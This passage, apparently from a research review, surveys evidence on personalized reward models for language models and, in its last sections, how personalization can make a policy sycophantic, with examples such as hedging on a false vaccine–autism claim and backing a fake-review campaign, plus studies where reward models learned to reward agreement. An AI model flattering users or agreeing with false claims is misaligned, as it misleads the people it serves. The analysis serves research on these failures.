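new W = W + η × v × (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

Here, η is the step size and v is a direction inside the model associated with higher reward. The raised T turns the list on its side, so that multiplying it by v gives a matrix. In the paper's simplified analysis, the update changes a new answer's reward by a positive constant times

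(k_chosen − k_rejected) · k_new

New answers gain reward if they resemble the chosen answer and lose it if they resemble the rejected one. In the earlier example, the formal, cold answer has features (0.9, 0.2) and the casual, warm one has (0.3, 0.8). If the user chose the formal answer, the difference is (0.6, −0.6), and a new answer with features (0.7, 0.3) gains 0.24 times the constant. If the user chose the casual answer instead, the new answer loses the same amount. In effect, the method adjusts the user's weights on thousands of unnamed features using one fixed formula, without repeated fitting.

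With test-time training, swapping the labels changed 77.81% of predictions. The rate can fall short of 100% because the shared reward may favour one answer by more than the user's correction can overcome. Accuracy on unseen pairs also improved, as these results for a model with half a billion parameters show:

| Method | Two user types | Four user types | PersonalLLM (120 simulated users) |
|---|---|---|---|
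| Global reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Past pairs in context | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Meta-learned user weights | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Test-time training | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

Test-time training was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the pairs in context, because the model didn't have to process the pairs each time it scored an answer.

All the users were simulated, each history contained four pairs, and the models had at most about a billion parameters. Larger models may make better use of the labels. Past choices helped the 70-billion-parameter judge in the SynthesizeMe test, where each example also came with a written explanation. But Ryan and colleagues didn't swap the labels, so some of the gain could have come from the topics and wording of past conversations.

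### Same labels, opposite preferences

Two white women, both 42 with college degrees, ask how to respond to a colleague's criticism. One always chooses the blunt answer and the other the gentle one. A judge that has only their demographic labels gets the same description for both, so it has no basis for scoring the answers differently for each woman. If it predicts "gentle" for both, its accuracy is 50%. To tell them apart, the judge needs information about each woman, such as a single past choice, rather than better statistics about women in their forties.

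Real raters who share a demographic label can disagree, as four women did about a Reddit comment in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026). The comment attacked laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. Two of the women rated it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one rated it very offensive. When told to answer as a woman, Llama 70B gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%.

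The best evidence on individuals comes from *Beyond Demographics* (2025), in which Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained a model on about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people. The ratings covered qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. For people in the training data, adding their age, gender, race and education improved predictions a little, but adding an arbitrary ID number for each person improved them much more. For new people, the demographic attributes made almost no difference. They had helped mainly with people whose combination of attributes was unique and so worked like an ID number. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* cites earlier work that similarly found that differences between individual annotators often exceed those between demographic groups.

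In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024), GPT-4 read the profiles of survey respondents and predicted their answers to 300 questions. It was right 62% of the time, and the majority vote of three crowdworkers who read the same profiles was right 63% of the time. This suggests that the profiles contained too little relevant information.

GPT-4 did better on PRISM, predicting 73% of choices. But it did equally well when given only the least important item in each profile, so most of its success probably came from recognizing answers that nearly everyone prefers. High accuracy from a judge given a persona is therefore weak evidence of personalization unless the same judge does worse without the persona.

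Labels can mislead even about a group's average. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the ratings of real groups with those of judges told to answer as a member of each group. The figures below are for instruction-tuned judges, meaning models trained to follow instructions as chatbots do, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group and quality rated | Group's difference from the average rating | Shift in the judges' ratings from adding the label |
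|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The first label exaggerated a real difference, the second created a difference where there was almost none, and the third moved ratings in the wrong direction. When rating offensiveness, judges told to answer as a Black person matched Black annotators less closely than judges given no label did.

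Even without labels, instruction-tuned judges matched white annotators better than Black or Asian ones. Before instruction tuning, labels brought models closer to every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning is a source of the stereotyping.

### A description the user can correct

Users can't interpret their user weights, but they can read and correct a written persona. For example, a user can delete "prefers religious perspectives" if it is wrong. The target levels in few-shot comparative regression are also easy to inspect, and a user could set them directly. Ryan and colleagues found that personas and examples produced with one model generally worked with another, so a user's corrections could carry over when a company changes its reward model.

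But a readable persona can still fit many people. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare personas with what PRISM participants had said they wanted from an AI. It rated 56% of the personas written by Llama 70B a strong match for the right person, but also rated 46–47% a strong match for a random person. A line such as "values clear, well-organized answers" fits so many people that few would think to correct it. Because a language model made the comparisons, the result doesn't show whether users would recognize themselves or whether their corrections would improve the predictions.

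Editing the persona may also have little effect on the scores. The prompt in SynthesizeMe also contains past choices, which produced the gain with the largest model. If a user deletes "likes short answers" but the examples still show them picking short answers, the judge may keep scoring short answers higher. Correcting this would require removing or relabelling those examples, and the label-swapping experiment suggests that relabelling might not work when the pairs are only in the prompt.

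Users also can't tell how the judge will use a true statement about them. The label "woman" accurately described the women who rated offensiveness, but it moved the judges' ratings away from theirs. A settings page would need to show people how a line in their persona changes the ranking of some real answers, so that they could correct the line's effect as well as its wording.

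## How well personalized reward models predict and serve real users

Developers want a personalized reward model to predict which answers a user will choose, and they want a policy that follows its scores to give that user better answers. A model can predict choices well without improving the policy's answers. Suppose it has learned that a user prefers 50-word answers to 300-word ones. That preference predicts many of the user's choices between existing answers, but it doesn't help best-of-N sampling if all the policy's candidates are about 100 words long. If the policy is instead trained to maximize the score, it may write five-word answers that the user dislikes.

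Personalized reward models should be compared with a global reward model, both on how well they serve users and on how well they predict users' choices. Most people prefer a correct, relevant answer to a bad one, so a model can predict many of a user's choices without any information about that user.

### Predicting recorded choices

Eldagla and colleagues measured what individual information adds with a method called Reward Basis Decomposition. It splits each user's weights into two parts:

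w_u = w_shared + d_u

The first part is the same for everyone, and d_u is how user u differs from it. After fitting both parts, the researchers set every d_u to zero and measured how much accuracy fell.

One test on Community Alignment used the English-language choices of 200 people who each supplied at least 50 preference pairs (median 225). A pretrained reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and the full method predicted 67.0%. Setting the individual terms to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so almost all of the gain came from the shared part. The individual terms did not improve accuracy even for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs.

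Personalization did not improve predictions for new users either. The researchers fitted the shared part to 140 people, then learned only d_u for each of the other 60. The shared part alone predicted 66.6% of the new users' choices. Adapting to five of a user's pairs lowered this to 65.4%, and adapting to 50 gave 66.1%. On PRISM, with 1,029 users and a median of 15 held-out pairs each, a user's own weights predicted their choices no better than the weights of another user picked at random.

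A null result like this could mean that the method can't find individual differences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data with built-in differences. For 60 simulated users with conflicting tastes, a single shared set of weights predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own weights predicted 91%. They also altered PRISM's data so that two groups of users had opposite preferences. With 15 pairs per user, the method's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

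These controls show that the method can detect large differences from little data. They leave the smallest detectable difference unknown, because even the weakest planted preference was half as large as the typical difference between two answers in the model's internal representation. Eldagla and colleagues accept that real tastes may be weaker, or may take a form that the method misses.

### The error in LoRe's results

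The same paper corrects the results of LoRe, the method that learns shared features and gives each user non-negative weights on them. In LoRe's released code, each chosen answer was a plain string but each rejected answer was a list, so the rejected text reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick the chosen answer from the punctuation, in both the training and test data. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers alike, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. They report that they traced the inflated results to this error through private correspondence with the LoRe team.

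On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe mostly memorized its training pairs. It predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of held-out ones, three points worse than the pretrained model.

An accuracy of 98% should have looked suspicious anyway, because people aren't that consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same 75 pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will repeat their choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. So if the remaining 32% were all reversals, even a perfect model could predict at most about 80% of these people's choices. Ten people are too few to estimate that limit precisely, and other datasets will have different limits, but an accuracy of 60–70% on real choices is not as poor as it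 looks.

### Comparing the methods on the same data

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, trained the main personalized reward models and a global one on three datasets, then adapted the personalized ones to new users. These are the accuracies on the new users' held-out choices:

| Reward model | Reddit summaries | PRISM | Pref-LaMP |
|---|---|---|---|
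| Global | 73.7% | 64.5% | 85.0% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 56.5% | 65.6% |
| LoRe, alternating training | not tested | 60.3% | 85.0% |
| PAL | 87.0% | 62.5% | 53.8% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 62.7% | 51.5% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.3% | 43.6% |

LoRe and PAL beat the global reward model by 9 and 13 points, respectively, on the summaries, where users differ in a simple two-way preference about style and the 31 new users had about 100 choices each. Every personalized model did worse than the global one on PRISM, where 139 new users had about 15 choices each.

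The main text of the paper gives a larger gap on PRISM, with the global model at 77.9% and the best personalized one at 74.3%. But those figures come from one test pair per user, 139 in all, so the standard error is about 3.5 points. The table above uses the full test set, where the gap is 1.8 points. Rezk and colleagues also trained a second global reward model, which averages its score over all the tokens of an answer. It predicted only 59.2% of the PRISM choices, so the scoring method affected accuracy more than personalization did.

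Results are similar on PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan and colleagues built from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, even though they kept only pairs on which several judges disagreed. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a global reward model predicted 64.3% of the PRISM choices, compared with 58.2% for VPL, 54.2% for PAL, and 56.5% for GPO, which feeds a user's past choices to a small additional network. On Chatbot Arena, the global model scored 68.3% and the other three between 55% and 57%. Some of the global model's lead probably comes from having more data, because it also trained on data that the filter had removed, including choices by people who had made too few to personalize for.

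Other teams have reported small gains on PRISM, such as 0.5 points for Cai and colleagues and 1.7 for Lee and colleagues. Ryan and colleagues also tried SynthesizeMe with seven newer language models as judges. It raised accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points in 12 of 14 tests, but these judges were still less accurate on PRISM than the global reward model. In all these experiments, information about the user changed accuracy on PRISM by a few points in either direction.

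### A benchmark built from personal criteria

Recorded choices reflect both personal taste and general quality. *Personalized RewardBench*, published in April 2026, tries to separate the two. It contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Every question comes with the user's past questions and about five criteria that a good answer for that user should meet. For example, one answer had to address how the user should talk to a supervisor.

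Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, a "chosen" one that met the personal criteria and a "rejected" one that deliberately didn't. Five annotators then rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers regenerated those that drew complaints. The chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the criteria, and the rejected ones averaged 1.4 to 1.5.

The best reward model, again Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.94% in its best subject, lifestyle. The paper presents this as evidence that current models struggle with personalization, but the general-purpose models never saw the user's history or criteria in the main test. A model that knows nothing about a user can't personalize, so its score measures how often a user's criteria match what people want in general. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97.8% and 99.1% when given the true criteria, so the difficulty is in working out what a user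 wants rather than in applying known criteria.

Reward models could also identify the chosen answers in other ways. The rejected answers had lower general quality, averaging 4.3 to 4.6 for helpfulness compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones, and were slightly less factual and relevant. A simple classifier using only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" picked the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time. The paper treats this as a sign that style reveals little about which answer was chosen, but several of the reward models scored no higher.

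Adding the user's raw history to the input made general-purpose reward models less accurate. These models had trained only on prompts and answers, and old questions don't directly show what the user wants now. The researchers then trained another language model, the planner, to infer the user's likely criteria from the question and the history. Reward models that received these criteria recovered their earlier accuracy and often exceeded it. Some of this improvement might have come from the question alone, since people who ask how to handle a difficult boss tend to want similar things. Testing a planner without access to the history would have shown how much the history contributed.

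The researchers also trained personalized reward models on choices from Chatbot Arena and tested them with and without a persona, a written summary of the user's past questions. The figures are averages over the three subjects:

| Method | 3B, no persona | 3B, persona | 8B, no persona | 8B, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |
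| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

The persona usually helped the 8-billion-parameter model and had mixed effects on the smaller one, but a standard reward model without the persona scored highest. We can learn little from these results about the original versions of VPL and PAL, which learn from a user's earlier choices. Each user in the benchmark has only one question and no recorded choices, so the researchers had to replace that part of both methods with text about the user. Some models in the "no persona" columns still received part of the user's history, so the table measures only the effect of adding the written persona.

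### From ranking answers to writing them

A benchmark score helps a developer choose a reward model if it predicts how well the model will steer a policy. *Personalized RewardBench* tests whether it does, using six general-purpose reward models and a small policy. In one experiment, each reward model picked the best of 16 candidate answers. In another, it supplied the reward for training the policy by reinforcement learning. A language model then checked whether the answers met the user's criteria.

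The reward models' ranking on the benchmark correlated at 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-16 sampling and at 0.37 with their ranking in reinforcement learning, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlations for PersonalRewardBench were lower, between 0.03 and 0.14. But with only six models, a random ordering would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The paper's defense of its rankings is that each accuracy rests on about a thousand pairs, which makes the individual scores more precise but doesn't increase the number of models.

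The correlation is weak because, although the best model on the benchmark was also the best at steering the policy, the worst model on the benchmark was second best at steering it. All six were global reward models that had no information about the users, so the experiment can't show whether personalized rewards improve answers.

Rezk and colleagues did steer policies with personalized rewards, using guided decoding. At each step, the system picks the token with the highest value of

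log-probability under the policy + λ × reward

where λ sets the strength of the reward. They define policy accuracy as the share of held-out preference pairs in which this combined score is higher for the chosen answer. It lies between ordinary accuracy and a test of written answers, because the policy takes part in the scoring but still writes nothing new.

On the summaries, LoRe also did well on policy accuracy, reaching 81% with the largest policy, compared with 60% for the global reward model and 65% for the policy without any reward. In general, though, a method's accuracy as a reward model only weakly predicted its policy accuracy. Kendall's τ between the methods' rankings on the two measures, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was between 0.08 and 0.31 on the summaries and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. At a τ of 0.2, the method with the higher reward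 accuracy also has the higher policy accuracy in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

On PRISM, VPL had the highest policy accuracy with the two smaller policies, by one or two points on 139 test pairs, despite a much lower reward accuracy than the global model. With the two larger policies, the global model was slightly ahead. Rezk and colleagues emphasize VPL's higher policy accuracy, but these data aren't really enough to tell which model was better.

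### Pref-LaMP and plain examples

Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and paper titles to test what a policy writes. The policy reads an abstract and writes a title, which Rezk and colleagues compare with the author's own. The dataset also has preference pairs, with the author's title as the chosen answer and a similar paper's title as the rejected one. A reward model can probably get many of these pairs right by checking which title fits the abstract, without knowing the author's style. That would explain why the global reward model scored 85%.

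The researchers scored titles with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share on a scale from 0 to 100. They also tried context personalization, putting eight of the author's past pairs in the policy's prompt, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the new abstract:

| Policy size (parameters) | No reward or examples | Global reward | LoRe | Random examples | Similar examples |
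|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

LoRe's reward accuracy was 19 points lower than the global model's, yet the titles the policy wrote with each were equally close to the real ones at every policy size. The personal part of the reward seems to have had hardly any effect on what the policy wrote. With the two larger policies, plain examples beat every reward model tested, and the advantage grew with policy size. Since even the largest policy here is tiny by current standards, a developer with a modern model has good reason to try examples first.

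The examples may not have taught the policy anything about the author. Eight real titles also show what academic titles look like in a particular field, so titles by other people in that field might have helped just as much. The experiment did not test this. Sharing a word is also a crude measure of similarity in style.

Pref-LaMP exposed a worse problem with a common way of evaluating these methods, which is to score the results with the same reward model that steered the policy. Guided decoding finds text that the reward model scores highly, so a high score from that model is almost guaranteed. Titles written under the global reward model beat the policy's ordinary titles 99.9% of the time when that model scored both. With the largest policy, titles guided by GenARM, a reward model designed for guided decoding, had a win rate of 99.8% under GenARM's own scores, although they were slightly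 further from the authors' titles than the ordinary ones were.

Guided decoding is also a hard test, because it needs scores for half-finished answers and most reward models are trained on complete ones. Best-of-N sampling scores only complete answers, but its results have also been mixed. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) had reward models choose among 64 candidate texts and measured how closely the chosen text resembled what the user had actually written about products and places. VPL did best among the methods that learn from a user's preference pairs. SynthesizeMe achieved only 1–2% of the possible improvement over a random pick, and the same kind of judge without a persona did no worse. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a reward model trained on one user's data was worse than a global one at choosing among candidate product reviews, and both fell far short of always choosing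 the best candidate.

VPL did worse than chance at ranking titles in Pref-LaMP but was the best of its group at choosing reviews. No method has performed best on every dataset, so good results on one kind of task are weak evidence of good results on another.

### When users judge the answers

People may not want answers that resemble their own writing, so the best test is to ask them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back people who had rated answers for the original PRISM dataset two years earlier. The 530 who returned each talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. One was the original model, and another had a written description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers trained the third on everyone's pooled PRISM choices. They trained the fourth on the same choices, but it also learned a short list of numbers for each participant,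 which it read before the prompt.

Participants preferred both trained versions to the original model and to the one with the written description, but the individually trained version was only marginally better than the pooled one. Eldagla and colleagues found the same pattern in reward models, where nearly all the benefit came from what the population had in common. The experiment here trained the policy directly, without a separate reward model, so it tests individual preference data rather than a personalized reward model. Tastes may also have changed in two years, which would hurt the individual version most. The pooled version can also adapt a little without knowing who the user is, since people who ask about the same topics may want similar answers.

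*PRISM-X* found that written descriptions of a person worked less well than training, while Pref-LaMP found that examples worked better than reward models. These results are compatible because the two studies gave the policy different information. Kirk and colleagues provided demographic details, sometimes with a summary of the person's preferences, whereas Rezk and colleagues provided samples of the exact kind of text the policy had to write.

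*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested context personalization with people's own data. The 87 participants used ChatGPT to compile a profile from their past conversations and added recent events from their lives. They then compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one from a model given nine relevant memories and one from the same model without them.

| Instruction about memories | Preferred answer with memories | Preferred answer without | About the same |
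|---|---|---|---|
| Use only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers selected questions for which the memories substantially changed the answer, so the lack of a clear benefit isn't due to the two answers being nearly identical. The study didn't change any reward, so it doesn't show that a personalized reward would do as badly.

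The study shows that automatic judges can be wrong about what users want. A language model that read the memories and both answers predicted 59.6% of the participants' clear preferences, and pretrained reward models averaged 58.8%. Both favoured the answers with memories much more often than the participants did. A reward model trained on other participants' judgements reached 72.8% on participants left out of its training data. It scored answers on 12 features, including whether they made unwarranted assumptions about the person, and used the same weights for everyone. So people share some preferences about how an assistant should use personal information, and a model can learn them without separate weights for each user.

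*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) also found that reward models trained on human ratings of personalized answers had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with such ratings, roughly the same as the strongest language-model judges. Simulated users have similar weaknesses. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, it ranked the four versions in much the same order as the real people did, but predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own consistency would allow. Many successes of personalized reward models rest on simulated users. Rezk and colleagues, for instance, found that PReF's version of PRISM has exactly 50 simulated judgements for each of 1,809 pairs of answers.

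### Why the gains are small

One possible explanation is that most people have made too few choices for a model to learn their preferences. Suppose 60% of a population picks the shorter answer and one user picks it 35% of the time. After 19 choices, the median in PRISM, the standard error of that user's rate is 11 percentage points, so a model could detect the difference, but not reliably. If the user's true rate were 50%, the model would need many more choices to detect it. SynthesizeMe also improves steadily with each additional pair from a user, which suggests that data is a constraint.

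But Eldagla and colleagues found no gain even for people with 250 or more pairs. Because 250 pairs come from only about 83 choices among four answers, they contain less information than 250 separate choices would, but they should still have been enough to reveal strong preferences. A shortage of data can therefore explain the results on PRISM better than those on Community Alignment.

Another possibility is that the datasets don't bring out lasting differences. PRISM's answers were short and differed mostly in style. People are also inconsistent, and the 68% agreement after three days means that much of what looks like individual taste in a single set of choices is chance. Community Alignment was meant to make the answers differ more by prompting for different values, but the individual terms still didn't help. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment's annotators differed in whether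 they liked lists or paragraphs. Either Reward Basis Decomposition missed this difference, or it decided too few choices to affect overall accuracy.

Accuracy misses some of what a personalized reward model learns about a user. If the population picks the shorter answer 60% of the time and a user picks it 75% of the time, a personalized model and a global one both predict "shorter" and score the same. Personalization improves accuracy only when a user's taste reverses the prediction. Lee and colleagues' method improved the predicted probabilities on PRISM much more than it improved accuracy, which fits a population whose members mostly lean the same way but to different degrees.

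The models' design may also keep them from capturing how users differ. Eldagla and colleagues kept the underlying reward model fixed, with features learned from pooled choices. Barreto and colleagues found that such features can leave out exactly what people disagree about. The planted differences don't rule this out, because the researchers defined them in terms of features the method already had. However, Rezk and colleagues let the underlying language model change during training and still saw no gain on PRISM, although their model was small. All of these methods would miss preferences that depend on the situation, because they give each user one fixed set of weights, or something close to it.

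Finally, real differences between people may be small for most prompts. The marginal gain in *PRISM-X* suggests this, as does the success of the shared direction on people whose data was not used to fit it. Orlikowski and colleagues did find that adding an arbitrary ID number for each person greatly improved predictions of how people rate politeness and offensiveness. This is evidence of stable differences between people, though some may be differences in how they use a rating scale. Such differences may matter less when someone compares two reasonable answers to an ordinary question.

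The positive results all come from populations with large, stable differences. In simulations by Barreto and colleagues, a reward-feature model chose better answers than a global one in best-of-N sampling, judged by the simulated users' own standards, and its lead grew as the number of candidates rose to 40. In a more realistic test, they used eight or ten public reward models, each trained on real human choices, as stand-ins for groups of people. A model adapted to a held-out "user" from 50 choices matched or beat the global model in most cases. But they kept only the pairs on which at least three of the public reward models differed from the majority, and a reward model, unlike a person, ranks a given pair the same way every time.

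The methods can work, but there is disagreement about whether real users are like the simulated ones. Of the explanations, I think the two most likely are that users differ little on ordinary prompts and that there is too little data to find the exceptions, but no existing experiment can distinguish between them.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The missing experiment would have several hundred people judge the same few hundred pairs of answers over several weeks, and judge a sample of the pairs twice. Half the pairs would be ordinary chatbot answers. In the other half, the two answers would differ in controlled ways, such as in bluntness or religious content. PRISM and Community Alignment can't replace this experiment because they weren't designed to have people repeat their choices.

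Repeated choices measure individual differences without relying on any reward model. Suppose person i picks answer A with probability p_i. If choices are independent, then for a given pair

agreement with oneself − agreement with a random other person = 2 × variance of p_i across people

In the earlier 60/40 population, people would agree with their own earlier choice 86% of the time and with someone else's 50% of the time, a gap of 36 points. If everyone had the same probabilities, the gap would be zero, however noisy their choices were. Each explanation predicts a different combination of results:

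| Explanation | Gap between self-agreement and agreement with others | Personalized model's advantage over the global one |
|---|---|---|
| Too few choices per person | Large | Grows as people make more choices |
| Datasets that miss stable differences | Large only for the controlled pairs | Appears only for the controlled pairs |
| Wrong form of model | Large | Stays near zero until the form changes |
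| Small real differences | Small for all pairs | Near zero for every model |

The same people should then judge new answers without knowing how the system produced them. One policy would produce three sets of answers, steered by the person's own reward model, a global one, and another participant's. A fourth set would come from a policy with the person's past choices in its prompt. The set steered by another participant's reward model, which PReF's test on volunteers lacked, matters most. If people like those answers as much as the ones steered by their own reward model, the system has improved its answers in general without personalizing them.

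## When adapting to a user becomes sycophancy

People sometimes choose an answer that agrees with them over one that is right, so even a reward model that predicts every one of a user's choices could make the policy sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a set of three studies from Meta, defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement: validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

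In one example, a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks about the mechanism. A sycophantic answer mentions various theories and calls the science complex and still debated. It never claims that vaccines cause autism, but a reader would come away thinking that scientists are divided, when they strongly reject the link.

A model can agree with a user who is right, respect their tastes, and sympathize with them without being sycophantic. It should agree with someone who says that antibiotics don't cure colds, and it should suggest something other than jazz when a user who dislikes jazz asks for dinner music. In another of the Meta examples, a parent whose daughter developed breathing problems after their landlord ignored mould for six months plans to use several accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. A good answer sympathizes with the parent's anger and then recommends one honest,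 documented review, while a sycophantic answer offers the same sympathy but goes along with the campaign.

Praise and agreement can also occur separately. A model can call a question insightful and then correct the mistake in it, or accept the mistake without flattering the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) builds test cases by independently varying whether the user's claim is correct and whether the answer praises the user.

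The definition is hardest to apply to opinions. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have not clearly distinguished sycophancy from personalization. In *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, Tolety, Mika and colleagues ask whether agreeing with a harmless opinion is sycophantic at all when no answer is objectively correct. A model that argues for a user's view on assisted dying may be flattering the user or showing steerable pluralism, and its answer would read the same either way. The Meta team puts claims based on faith or values in a separate category and says a model should engage with them respectfully without endorsing or challenging them.

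### When agreement and correctness coincide

Suppose a user states a belief in each of ten prompts and chooses between an answer that agrees and one that disagrees. All ten beliefs are correct. The user picks the agreeing answer eight times and the disagreeing answer twice, only because it was better written. Someone who usually prefers correct answers would make these choices, and so would someone who usually prefers agreement.

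A reward model with one weight for correctness and one for agreement cannot separate the two. In every pair, the agreeing answer is also the correct one, so its reward is higher by the sum of the two weights. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a rate of 80% whenever that sum is 1.39. If the user is wrong, the agreeing answer gains the agreement weight and the other answer gains the correctness weight, so only the difference between the weights counts:

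| Weight on correctness | Weight on agreement | Chance of picking the agreeing answer when the user is right | When the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 80% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |

A thousand more pairs of this kind would not help, but a couple of pairs in which the user is wrong would. If the user had been wrong in the last two pairs and had picked the correction both times, those choices would be 16 times as probable under the first row as under the third (0.8² against 0.2²). For such a pair, the user has to state a false belief and then see a good correction next to an answer that endorses the belief.

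If preference data doesn't distinguish agreement from correctness, a reward model may well learn to reward agreement, which is often easier to detect from the text. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) deliberately created a similar ambiguity by adding "Yes, you are right." to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) used the same proportions with a different stock opening. When the opening appeared equally often in chosen and rejected test answers, a standard reward model trained on the altered data was about 11% less accurate than one trained on unaltered data, because it had learned to rely on the opening. Both experiments used global reward models, and a fixed phrase is much easier to find and remove than agreement in general.

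Personalization makes sycophancy harder to avoid because users choose between answers that agree or disagree with their own beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest that a rater might prefer agreement with a false claim because it feels more supportive or because the rater shares the mistake. They conjecture, but have not tested, that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The developer of a global reward model can ask other people to rate the answers, but doing so for a personalized reward model would discard the information about the user that it is supposed to learn.

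### How training amplifies the preference

Even a modest preference for agreement can change a policy considerably. Suppose the original policy agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. The standard training objective scales each answer's probability in proportion to e^(β × reward), so the trained policy agrees 54% of the time at β = 1 and 90% of the time at β = 3. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, training increases agreement with a false claim exactly when the average value of e^(β × reward) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections.

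A personalized reward can increase or reduce a policy's agreement with false claims. In the same example at β = 1, a user whose record favours corrections by 1 would get a policy that agrees with the false claim only 14% of the time.

Under weak training pressure, the outcome depends on the average reward gap, which Shapira and colleagues trace to the pairs in which one answer agrees with the false claim and the other corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, the gap equals the average log-odds of choosing agreement in those pairs. This average can be negative even if people prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose people choose agreement 55% of the time in each of nine pairs, but only 5% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing is dangerous. The log-odds are 0.2 for each of the nine and −2.9 for the tenth, so the average is negative and the reward favours correction.

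To see how common the problem is, the same team took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public global reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-N sampling chose sycophantic answers more often on those prompts and less often on the rest.

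The smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false claim. In the first example, a penalty of 1 would keep agreement at the original 30%. The user who favours corrections would need no penalty. Recognizing false claims and agreement reliably during training is hard because people often imply their beliefs without stating them. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with the penalty.

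### Do people actually choose agreement?

The first Meta study looked for this bias in three datasets of human choices. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains choices by crowdworkers asked to judge as if they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public on answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment is the five-country dataset designed to bring out differing values. A language model that had matched human labels on about 92% of test cases rated how valid each user's claim was and how strongly each answer supported it.

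The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

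The overall bias toward agreement is weak, and a tie between the two answers was the most common result. Some of the bias is appropriate, because people should prefer agreement with valid claims. Chatbot Arena is the worrying case because its largest gap is on invalid claims about morals and relationships. That would fit the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in many other ways, including who took part and what they judged.

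Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not simply teach models to flatter. But they note that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward. This is the same ambiguity as in the ten pairs, on a larger scale. They studied the data used to train reward models but did not train any. The gaps they report are averages over many people, so the small gap in Community Alignment could hide differences between annotators who like validation and those who prefer to be challenged. A personalized reward model would learn each person's tendency.

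### Scoring criteria that reward validation

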